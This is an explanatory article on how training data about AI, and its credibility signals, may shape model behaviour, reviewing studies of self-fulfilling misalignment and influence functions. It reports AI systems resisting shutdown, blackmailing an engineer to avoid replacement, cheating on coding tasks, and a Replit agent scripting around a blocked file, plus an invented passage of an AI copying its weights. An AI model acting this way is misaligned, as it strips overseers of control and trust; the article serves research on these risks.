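# Source credibility signals for writing about AI in language model training data

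## What is a credibility signal, and what does a model see of a document's source?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Companies and research institutes train them on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, with smaller shares of scientific papers, code and reference works. Lately, other models have also written a large share of the training text. A good deal of the training text is about artificial intelligence, including novels in which machines rebel, forum speculation, press reports, company announcements and research papers. A human reader can usually tell these kinds of writing apart and interprets each accordingly, but a model in training normally receives the text without a label identifying which kind it is.

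A credibility signal is anything in a document, attached to it or inferable about it that indicates how far a reader can rely on its claims. The term comes from research on online misinformation. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) uses a definition of a signal as a small piece of information used as evidence in judging credibility. It may be a measurable feature of the content, metadata about the content, or a fact about whoever supplied it. Credibility in this sense differs from truth, because a careful page can still be wrong and an unreliable one can be right by luck.

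A language model that gave a parody site and an encyclopedia equal weight would get facts wrong. Some researchers also suspect that training a model on many stories about badly behaved AIs makes it behave badly, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. This would be less of a concern if models treated fiction as fiction.

### How web pages become training text

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the few whose makers have published every later step. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents. They stripped out the HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page, and kept the text. Filters then removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages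 not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion; exact copies alone made up 67% of the 38.8 billion.

Small classifiers then sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 levels of "quality". The team drew the web pages for its training mix from these 480 buckets, repeating the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The full mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Web pages supplied 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%.

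No step in this sequence checks whether a page's claims are true. The quality classifier comes closest, but it was trained with chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions from the ELI5 collection as good examples, and ordinary web text as bad examples. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation.

Most information about where a page came from never reaches the model. *CuraWeb* (2026) follows the common practice of keeping the main body of each page and discarding headers, footers and advertisements. Human readers often learn from those discarded parts that a page is satire, sponsored content or a chapter of a serial. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its method with four other ways of building a web corpus, none of which extracts metadata such as the publication date. The web address is often stored in a separate field beside the text, but standard training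 uses only the text. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) points out that losing the address also means losing the outlet's identity, the country code at the end of the address, and regional domain names.

It is often impossible to check how well this description fits a given commercial model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model entries from 17 families, notes that naming Common Crawl as a source does not reveal which pages a developer used or how it processed them before training.

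### What training rewards

During training the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the loss on that text is slightly lower, and continues with more text.

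A language model is trained to predict the next token in a document, whether or not the document is true. Suppose that "2+2=" is followed by "4" in 99 documents out of a hundred and by "5" in the other. If nothing else distinguishes the documents, the model with the lowest average loss gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and "5" a probability of 0.01. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models, uses the same sum to defend training on about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text, most of it unverified. The team did not check the mathematical solutions or run the generated code. They argue that each token is a label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" is one wrong label among thousands of right ones, and throwing out the whole document would waste the rest. This argument is sound for errors scattered at random, but it is weaker for a mistake that many documents share, because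 the wrong token is then the usual one.

Developers apply next-token prediction in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest; the biggest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters (weights), was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, which was 1.9 trillion tokens for that model. These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through example dialogues, training on people's or programs' preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of each attempt and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Post-training can reward an answer for being correct, but the scoring covers tasks like search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and does not label which pretraining documents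 were reliable.

Midtraining can also remove clues that pretraining left in place. In the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, 5.9% of the tokens come from a synthetic question-and-answer set called "Reddit To Flashcards". Turning a forum user's guess into a flashcard removes the slang and replies that made it look like a guess, so it looks like an answer.

### One passage in three forms

Here is an invented passage as a model would ordinarily meet it:

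```
At 02:14 the operators sent the shutdown command. The system
did not comply. It copied its weights to a second server and
left one line in the log: "I have work to finish."
```

This could open a thriller. It could equally come from a laboratory's incident report, or from a forum post that passes on a rumour, and nothing in the words settles which. The next version has a web address in front:

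```
URL: midnight-fiction.example

At 02:14 the operators sent the shutdown command. The system
did not comply. It copied its weights to a second server and
left one line in the log: "I have work to finish."
```

And the last has a tag, a short marker that states the document's source, kind, quality or value:

```
KIND: short story, events invented

At 02:14 the operators sent the shutdown command. The system
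did not comply. It copied its weights to a second server and
left one line in the log: "I have work to finish."
```

The address form follows the template in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). Metadata conditioning means training a model to predict a document given information about it, such as its address. Gao and colleagues computed the loss only on the document's own tokens, so the model learned to use addresses without learning to write them. They were motivated by the contrast described above between human readers and models. On the web, the name of Apple's chief executive appears both in a biography and in a meme saying that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and ordinary pretraining treats the two as equivalent samples.

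A document's address is a fact about it, and it helps only if the model has seen enough text from that site to associate it with a kind of writing. A tag records somebody's judgment, which can be more direct but can also be mistaken.

### Where the signals are

Some signals are in the text itself: its style, citations and hedging, and whether it gives dates and figures. They mostly survive when a web page is stripped, so they are the signals a model still has in the bare form of the shutdown passage. They are also easy to fake. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write thousands of documents around false claims, styled as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then trained another model on them. One claim was a bogus theory about Fibonacci numbers in stock trading. The trained model later defended it by citing a named researcher's work from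 2018, brain scans at Stanford and an analysis of 14 million trades.

Other signals, such as the address and the tag, are attached to the text from outside. Srba and colleagues call these context-based signals and include the domain's reputation, the posting user's record, and the number of shares. A plain-text corpus contains almost none of them.

The remaining kind of signal is whether documents agree or conflict with each other. A fact-checker uses it deliberately, by comparing a claim with an encyclopedia or a research study. A model sees the relevant documents at scattered points in its training, so any comparison has to happen through its weights. Preparing the corpus also distorts the evidence. Ettinger and colleagues note that the number of copies of a page on the web is a weak sign of its quality, and that removing duplicates discards this sign. They then reintroduce repetition for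 pages that their classifier scored highly, so how often a model sees a document depends partly on how much the document resembles a good chatbot answer. Agreement between machine-written documents can also mislead, because a thousand documents from one generator can agree and still count as only one source.

### What credibility is not

Genre is easier to measure than credibility, but it is not a reliable substitute for it. The journalist Jayson Blair published fabricated news reports in *The New York Times*, a respected newspaper. Linguists who compared Blair's false articles with genuine ones found the false ones less dense with information and less confident in tone, so the text did contain some signal that they were false, though Srba and colleagues note that the analysis covers only one reporter. Fiction can also be accurate about real things, as when a novel set at sea correctly describes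 how to reef a sail.

Good writing is also an unreliable signal of credibility. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, an early large model. When run on articles from American high school newspapers, the filter favoured larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not align with factuality or literary acclaim.

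Credibility also differs from moral approval, and the difference matters especially for writing about AI. A laboratory might publish a careful account of a test in which its own model sabotaged a shutdown procedure. The account is credible, but it describes conduct that a developer would strongly want a model not to imitate. A sentimental story about a robot that always tells the truth describes conduct worth imitating, but it isn't a credible account. A developer who labels documents by how good their AI characters are is therefore not labelling how credible the documents are.

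### Recognising a source and discounting it

Whether a model knows what kind of source a text comes from is a separate question from whether that knowledge changes what it learns from the text. Here, a model "knows" the kind of source if it names it when asked, or if its predictions shift with the source. A model discounts a source if training on that source's claims changes the model's answers elsewhere less than training on the same claims from a better source would.

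There is good reason to expect the first. An ideal predictor that was unsure of a text's source would weigh up the possibilities:

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(source s | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, source s)

Each term in the sum represents one possible source, weighted by how likely that source is. After "The system did not comply", a thriller would probably continue with menace, while an incident report would probably give a time stamp and a suspected cause. A model that guesses the source better can predict the next sentence better, which lowers its loss. Next-token prediction therefore rewards telling sources apart wherever the difference affects the words. But no term in the formula measures whether source s is right about the world, so predicting a crank accurately lowers the loss as much as predicting a physicist accurately.

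What a model learns in training affects its answer when someone later asks it plainly whether AI systems resist being shut down. That question has no web address and doesn't read like a thriller. From the shutdown passage, the model may have learned that AI systems copy themselves in stories like this one, or that they copy themselves in general. Both lessons can give the passage's words the same probability, and hence the same loss, so the passage alone does not determine which one the model learns, but other documents might. If the corpus also holds many factual reports of systems that shut down without resisting, a model that didn't distinguish fact from fiction would predict those reports badly, and training would push it to distinguish them. That pressure is weak when nearly everything in the corpus on a subject is fiction.

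*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to predict two sources equally well but internalized more from one of them. In the paper's terms, a model has internalized a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send a visitor to Rome. The researchers trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on artificial statements from two sources, only one of them consistently reliable, and marked each source with a random string of letters. When new statements carried the same marks, the model internalized more from the source that had been reliable. Its training loss was essentially identical for both sources, so the difference could not be detected from the loss.

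That result is encouraging, but it comes from a small model and a task built to make reliability matter. Slocum and colleagues found a less encouraging result in a model of 70 billion parameters. After training on documents that presented gravity as following an inverse cube law, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, even though it could identify the error when shown a text that made the same claim and asked what was wrong with it. This tested whether the model could recognise a false claim, which is not quite the same as recognising a poor source. When the team rewrote their documents to add or remove reputable people and institutions, it had no strong effect on how far the model adopted the claims.

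## Does writing about AI in the training data change how models behave?

A model that learns a false law of gravity will answer physics questions less accurately. Claims about how AI systems behave could also affect how the model itself behaves, because it is an AI system and its developers will later tell it so. This is the idea behind self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

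### How the hypothesis works

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in an essay in March 2025. It works as a chain:

1. The training data contains a lot of text in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown.
2. By learning to predict this text, a model comes to expect such conduct from the AI systems in it.
3. The expectation spreads beyond those documents to AI systems in general.
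4. Developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and the model acts as it expects an AI assistant to act.
5. Post-training leaves the expectation in place, at least for situations it did not cover.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

A credibility signal would stop a model from applying the expectations it learns from thrillers to AI systems in general. But the signal would help only with text that deserves little trust. A model that gave more weight to reliable sources would also learn more from laboratories' accurate reports of models that cheated or schemed.

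### Pretraining with more and less AI discourse

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch and varying the text about AI (AI discourse, for short). The models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each saw 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. There were four main versions:

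- The unfiltered model had ordinary data, with whatever AI discourse the web supplied.
- The filtered model had the same kind of data with most AI discourse removed.
- A third model had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, at about 1% of its tokens.
- A fourth had the ordinary data plus the same share of synthetic documents about AIs behaving well.

The filter was a blocklist that removed any document containing a name such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", a general term such as "LLM", or a combination of a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the team filled the gaps by repeating documents from the remaining data. They accepted many false positives in order to miss as little writing about AI as possible. For example, the filter removed a news report about a public meeting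 on military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University.

To test the models, the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers the model being tested two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI systems that escape human control. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook.

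The synthetic documents were built around the article questions. For each one, other models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and took the good or the bad action. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect carries over. These are the rates at which the base models picked the misaligned action when the prompt said they were an AI:

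| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, and the effect held on the textbook questions. Those questions had the same author, format and subject as the others, so this is modest generalisation. The result is still strong evidence that documents about AI can change which answers a base model picks when it is told that it is an AI.

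The evidence for the harmful half of the hypothesis is weaker. A model that guesses between two options scores 50%. The unfiltered model was not far from that, and adding the bad-AI documents brought it to about 50%. They made no difference on the textbook questions. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so this tendency pulls a score towards 50% and may explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

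The filtering result also doesn't show which kind of AI discourse caused the harm. The blocklist removed thrillers, safety research, product news and machine-learning tutorials together, so the filtered model differs from an ordinary one in more than its exposure to stories about villainous AI. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored closer to random than the others, which the team attributed to a poor grasp of how an "AI system" should behave.

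Adding the bad-AI documents late in training gave clearer evidence of harm. When the team left pretraining unchanged and added them only in midtraining, the base model picked the misaligned action on 67% of article questions. When they added them in a final extra stage, about 1% of the base model's training, it did so on 74%. Both rates are well above guessing, and the textbook questions showed the same pattern, at 60% and 68%. These late additions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, at most a tenth of the amount given to models that saw the documents throughout training.

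Adding the same 500 million tokens of documents about good AIs in the final stage reduced misalignment to 1%, so the data a model is trained on last evidently has a large effect. Ordinary writing about AI, however, is spread throughout pretraining, where even 5 billion extra tokens about bad AIs changed the score by only six points.

### What is left after post-training

People rarely use base models, so the hypothesis matters in practice only if the effect persists after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then applied preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the article questions again, both with bare instructions and with a prompt describing the model as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

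| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training | With the "helpful, honest" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered data | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, filtered data | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad AIs, final stage only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
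| Good AIs, final stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The benefit of the good-AI documents shrank but remained. Filtering the corpus as well added little. Among base models with good-AI documents throughout, filtering cut misalignment from 9% to 4%, and post-training mostly closed that gap. A developer who adds enough good examples may therefore gain little by also removing the bad ones, at least on these questions.

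After post-training, the model given bad-AI documents throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered model, which appears to contradict the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that frequent exposure to a behaviour from early on makes a model represent it more clearly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. They have no explanation for why the same model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still receiving bad-AI documents. The models given such documents only late remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model after post-training, as the hypothesis predicts.

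The link between being called an AI and acting like one also appears in the post-trained models, though unevenly. When the prompt added "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model's misalignment rose from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. The filtered model, which had seen little about AIs, changed by about one point at most, which is consistent with the hypothesis. However, the model with bad-AI documents throughout did not change either, and this counts against it.

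These figures are from the February 2026 version of the study. An earlier version, posted in December 2025, had a different design and reached different conclusions about post-training. It used about a billion synthetic tokens, added them in midtraining, and put the good-AI documents only into filtered data. After post-training, the model with bad-AI documents was misaligned on 60% of questions, compared with 46% for the unfiltered model. Further training on multiple-choice and coding tasks moved both models' misalignment rates back towards those of their base models. In the February version, longer training of this kind left every model's rate about the same as it was after post-training. The effect on base models appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than either version's findings about how post-training changes it.

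Each condition also had only one training run. The team measured how much the results varied with the wording of the prompt, but lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining and measure how much they varied by chance. Small gaps, such as the one between 45% and 51%, may therefore be due to chance. Post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information.

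Good-AI documents also did not protect against a different cause of misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Such narrow training is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and all four did. No pretraining mix was consistently better than the others.

### Did the kind of document matter?

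The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. This range is useful for studying credibility signals because the same scenario could appear as a finding or as a plot. But the team pooled all the forms in training and the results are averages over them, so they do not show whether a news report of an AI sabotaging its overseers affected the model more than a film plot about the same thing.

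The appendices contain one comparison by type of document. The team took filtered data and added different sets of good-AI texts in midtraining. One set was the scenario documents, and another was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction set had 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens, or about 170,000 tokens per text, about the length of a novel. A further set told stories about a being with an invented name. The scenario documents reduced misalignment far more than the fiction did.

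The comparison cannot show that the model discounted the novels because they were novels, since the two sets differ in at least two other ways. The scenario documents describe the same dilemmas as the test questions, whereas the novels describe other events, such as a raft trip down the Mississippi. Nearly every sentence in the scenario documents is also about what the AI does and why, while most of a novel is plot and scenery. Tice and colleagues name both differences as possible reasons the novels had less effect, and think the resemblance to the test may be the main one. The more effective scenario set also included some science fiction.

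A fair test would change only the signs of genre and keep the events, length and density constant. For the earlier shutdown passage, that would mean training one model on the thriller and another on the incident report.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reused the documents from Tice and colleagues in a setting closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs, totaling about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about bad AIs. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to reason, including through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

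On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the good-AI model scored best of the three and the bad-AI model worst, as expected. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three scored much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The order did not hold when the researchers tested the models in conversations. Their seven tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of the tests. The good-AI model did better on the blackmail test, and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

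Both models did at least as well on every conversation test as the model with no added documents. This is hard to explain if models simply copy the characters they read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents might make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. If so, part of the benefit that other studies attribute to good examples could come from the subject matter alone, and a fair control would be documents about bad AIs rather than no documents.

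In the last group of tests, the models worked as agents, taking actions over several steps. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Results varied from task to task, and on average the three models did not differ significantly.

This experiment is the best evidence that the effect stays close to the training material, but it tested only one training setup. The 340 million tokens may have been too few, though Tice and colleagues got their large late effects with about 500 million in a smaller model. The documents were added between pretraining and reasoning training, so the experiment does not show what years of AI discourse spread through pretraining might do. The researchers also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. A commercial model would have safety training, which could either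 strengthen the effect or remove it. Finally, models trained on many documents about AI tests may just be better at recognizing when they are being tested, which would raise their scores without making them safer.

### The case that the effect is minor

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. The piece responds to readers who thought that publishing the scenario might help bring about the events it describes.

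The essay's chief example is Claude 4, then the current Claude model. Its training data contained as much about the Terminator as any other model's, yet it mostly behaved like the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be. It even seemed to reflect its developer's interest in animal welfare, which most web writing and most fictional robots lack. Its unintended habits, such as flattery, looked more like by-products of post-training rewards than like anything from fiction.

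The group also expects misalignment to come from a different source, reinforcement learning on hard tasks. This training rewards success, and a model that has learned to succeed by any means may treat rules as obstacles. The essay describes an AI agent on the coding platform Replit that kept trying to edit a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get round the block. Science fiction in the training data isn't needed to explain what the agent did. The group expected reasoning training to grow from between 1% and 10% of computing power to about half by 2026. It guessed that this training's share of influence over a model's values would grow too, but says it knows of no formal argument for that.

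The essay's direct evidence is a 2025 experiment by Hu and others at Anthropic. They trained one version of Claude on invented documents stating that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents stating that it never does. The first version cheated more. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour cut the cheating steeply, but in one setting a slight increase remained, which the researchers did not explain. They add that documents are more prominent in a special late stage of training than in the middle of pretraining. Results from Tice and colleagues on late insertion support this for base models.

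The group's arguments about what writers should do are the hardest to dispute. One more scenario adds very little to the total amount of text. If the problem turns out to be real, developers can clean their data or add good examples, which is far more practical than asking the world to stop discussing AI risk. But all the writing that mentions AI may together make up a sizeable share of a web corpus, even allowing for false positives in the 9.30% that Tice and colleagues flagged.

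A more serious weakness in the essay's main argument is that Claude 4's good behavior shows only that post-training works in the situations it covers. A reader commented under the essay that a model far enough outside those situations may fall back on the characters it learned in pretraining. If so, ordinary conversations would not show whether a model had learned to act like the Terminator.

### Claude and the blackmail test

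Anthropic later came to a similar view of one of its own failures. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. It settles mainly on the last explanation. Almost all the safety training had used ordinary conversations, whereas the model in the blackmail scenario works as an agent with tools.

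Part of their evidence came from a related test about sabotaging a rival's cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had evidently tied good behaviour more firmly to the name "Claude" than to AIs in general. The model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

The team then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They took a base model and trained it further on 14 million tokens of machine-written stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. After the same short course of chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories. A larger training mix combined stories with synthetic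 document finetuning (further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true), using claims about Claude's constitution and character. This mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues describe the stories as clearly fictional, yet the stories changed the model's behaviour. This matters for credibility signals because the model had enough cues to recognise the stories as fiction. Either it did not use those cues to limit what it learned, or the limit did not prevent the change.

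The second possibility matters because Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the blackmail prompt for the opening of a dramatic story. Suppose a model has learned that AIs blackmail people in thrillers but not in offices. If it then meets a prompt that reads like a thriller, it will continue the thriller and behave badly, even though its sense of genre is working. A "fiction" label cannot prevent this unless the model also learns that its own situation is never fiction, even when it looks like fiction.

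The baseline model was trained without the extra documents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the good conduct in the stories from the effect of adding more text about AI. OpenAI's results show why this distinction matters. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories are needed. Some later stories showed characters setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The team thinks this emphasis on psychological health helped, but acknowledges that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

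Press coverage claimed more than the experiments showed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Its experiments added stories about good AI, but none removed the stories about evil AI to see whether the blackmail stopped.

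### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

The effects OpenAI found faded after reinforcement learning, while those Anthropic found lasted. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had first been trained on documents about the constitution stayed ahead of a baseline throughout.

The later training may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's rewarded good behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, but did not reward good conduct. The documents also differed. OpenAI used scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions, whereas Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the reasons behind it.

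*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that documents influence a model by changing the effect of later training. The researchers first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. On this account, text about AI affects what a model learns from later training, so measuring its behaviour before that training would miss much of the effect.

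It is less certain how well this training generalises. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did little to improve the model's results on separate, broader audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which people faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, produced equally good results on the tests and better results on the audits.

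Even the better methods have limits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, there may be many more situations like the blackmail test, where post-training has little effect and what the model learned about AIs in pretraining could still influence its behaviour.

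## Where do a model's statements about its own nature come from?

A chatbot asked whether it is conscious will usually say no, but it may say yes if told to ignore its guidelines. Both answers are self-descriptions, which are statements a model makes about its own nature, states, abilities or motives. Labelling the novels and forum posts in a model's pretraining data might change a self-description the model learned from them, but it would do little to change one that came from post-training.

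### Tracing an output to training text

The easiest way to trace an output is to count how often its key phrases occur in a corpus. The search tool infini-gram does this for trillions of tokens. It keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. A count shows that a model could have learned a phrase from the corpus, but not that it did, and it leaves out passages that express the same idea in other words.

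*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that looks for the sources of a model's answer in its training data. It works with the Allen Institute's open OLMo models and searches all their training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the data and cannot be extended without breaking the match. It keeps the stretches with the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

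The user can also see the original web address of most pretraining documents and use it to judge how reliable the source was. But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a match caused an answer.

Matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when variables were renamed, because every new name broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgements by an OLMo 2 model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. A statement such as "I would rather not be shut down" could likewise come from training text that shares few words with it.

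To show that documents caused an output, researchers can train a second model without them and compare the two, as Tice and colleagues did with AI discourse. The result applies to the removed documents as a group, not to any one of them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on retraining to check its findings.

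### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show. They start from the finished model and ask how one more copy of a document would have changed a chosen output:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

- z is the training document.
- θ stands for the model's weights after training.
- f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the answer "I do not consent to being shut down".
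- ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes as each weight increases. The raised T turns this list on its side so that it can be multiplied.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the document, and ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes as each weight increases.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated effect smaller for weights that the rest of the data holds firmly in place.

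The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Dividing the influence by N, the number of training documents, gives the estimated change in f from one extra copy of z.

Take a toy model with a single weight and a million training documents. Suppose that increasing the weight raises the log-probability of the refusal at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on a science fiction passage at a rate of 3. If H is 4, then:

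influence = −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5

One more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of refusing by 1.5 millionths, too little to notice. A hundred thousand passages with the same influence would add 0.15, if the estimate held for a change that large. That would raise the probability of refusing from 0.20 to about 0.23.

A real model has billions of weights, so its Hessian is far too large to invert exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that worked for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. The approximation covers only some of a model's layers and describes small changes around the final weights. Other researchers had already found that influence functions often give poor predictions of the results of retraining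 a neural network.

### The assistant that refused to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to an answer from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A user had told it that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant replied that it enjoyed living and learning, and that it did not consent. The team ranked pretraining passages by their influence on this reply, for models of two sizes.

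For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, but little else. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and another about an Israeli coalition crisis. For the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the top passages were science fiction about humanlike AIs, often ones that wanted to survive. The most influential was a scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The second most influential described a man dying of thirst in a desert.

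In other conversations, the assistant had said that it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources, and had planned a paperclip factory that would defend itself against attempts to stop production. The large model's top passages for these replies were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. One explained why a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch. A "fiction" tag would cover the Hal scene but not these articles, and a tag for credible sources might make a well-argued warning more influential.

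The team found no near-copies of the replies in the data and concluded that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, behaviour described in its training data. The evidence is only suggestive and covers a few replies. The team searched only part of the pretraining corpus and calculated influence on pretrained models, although the assistant that wrote the replies had also been post-trained.

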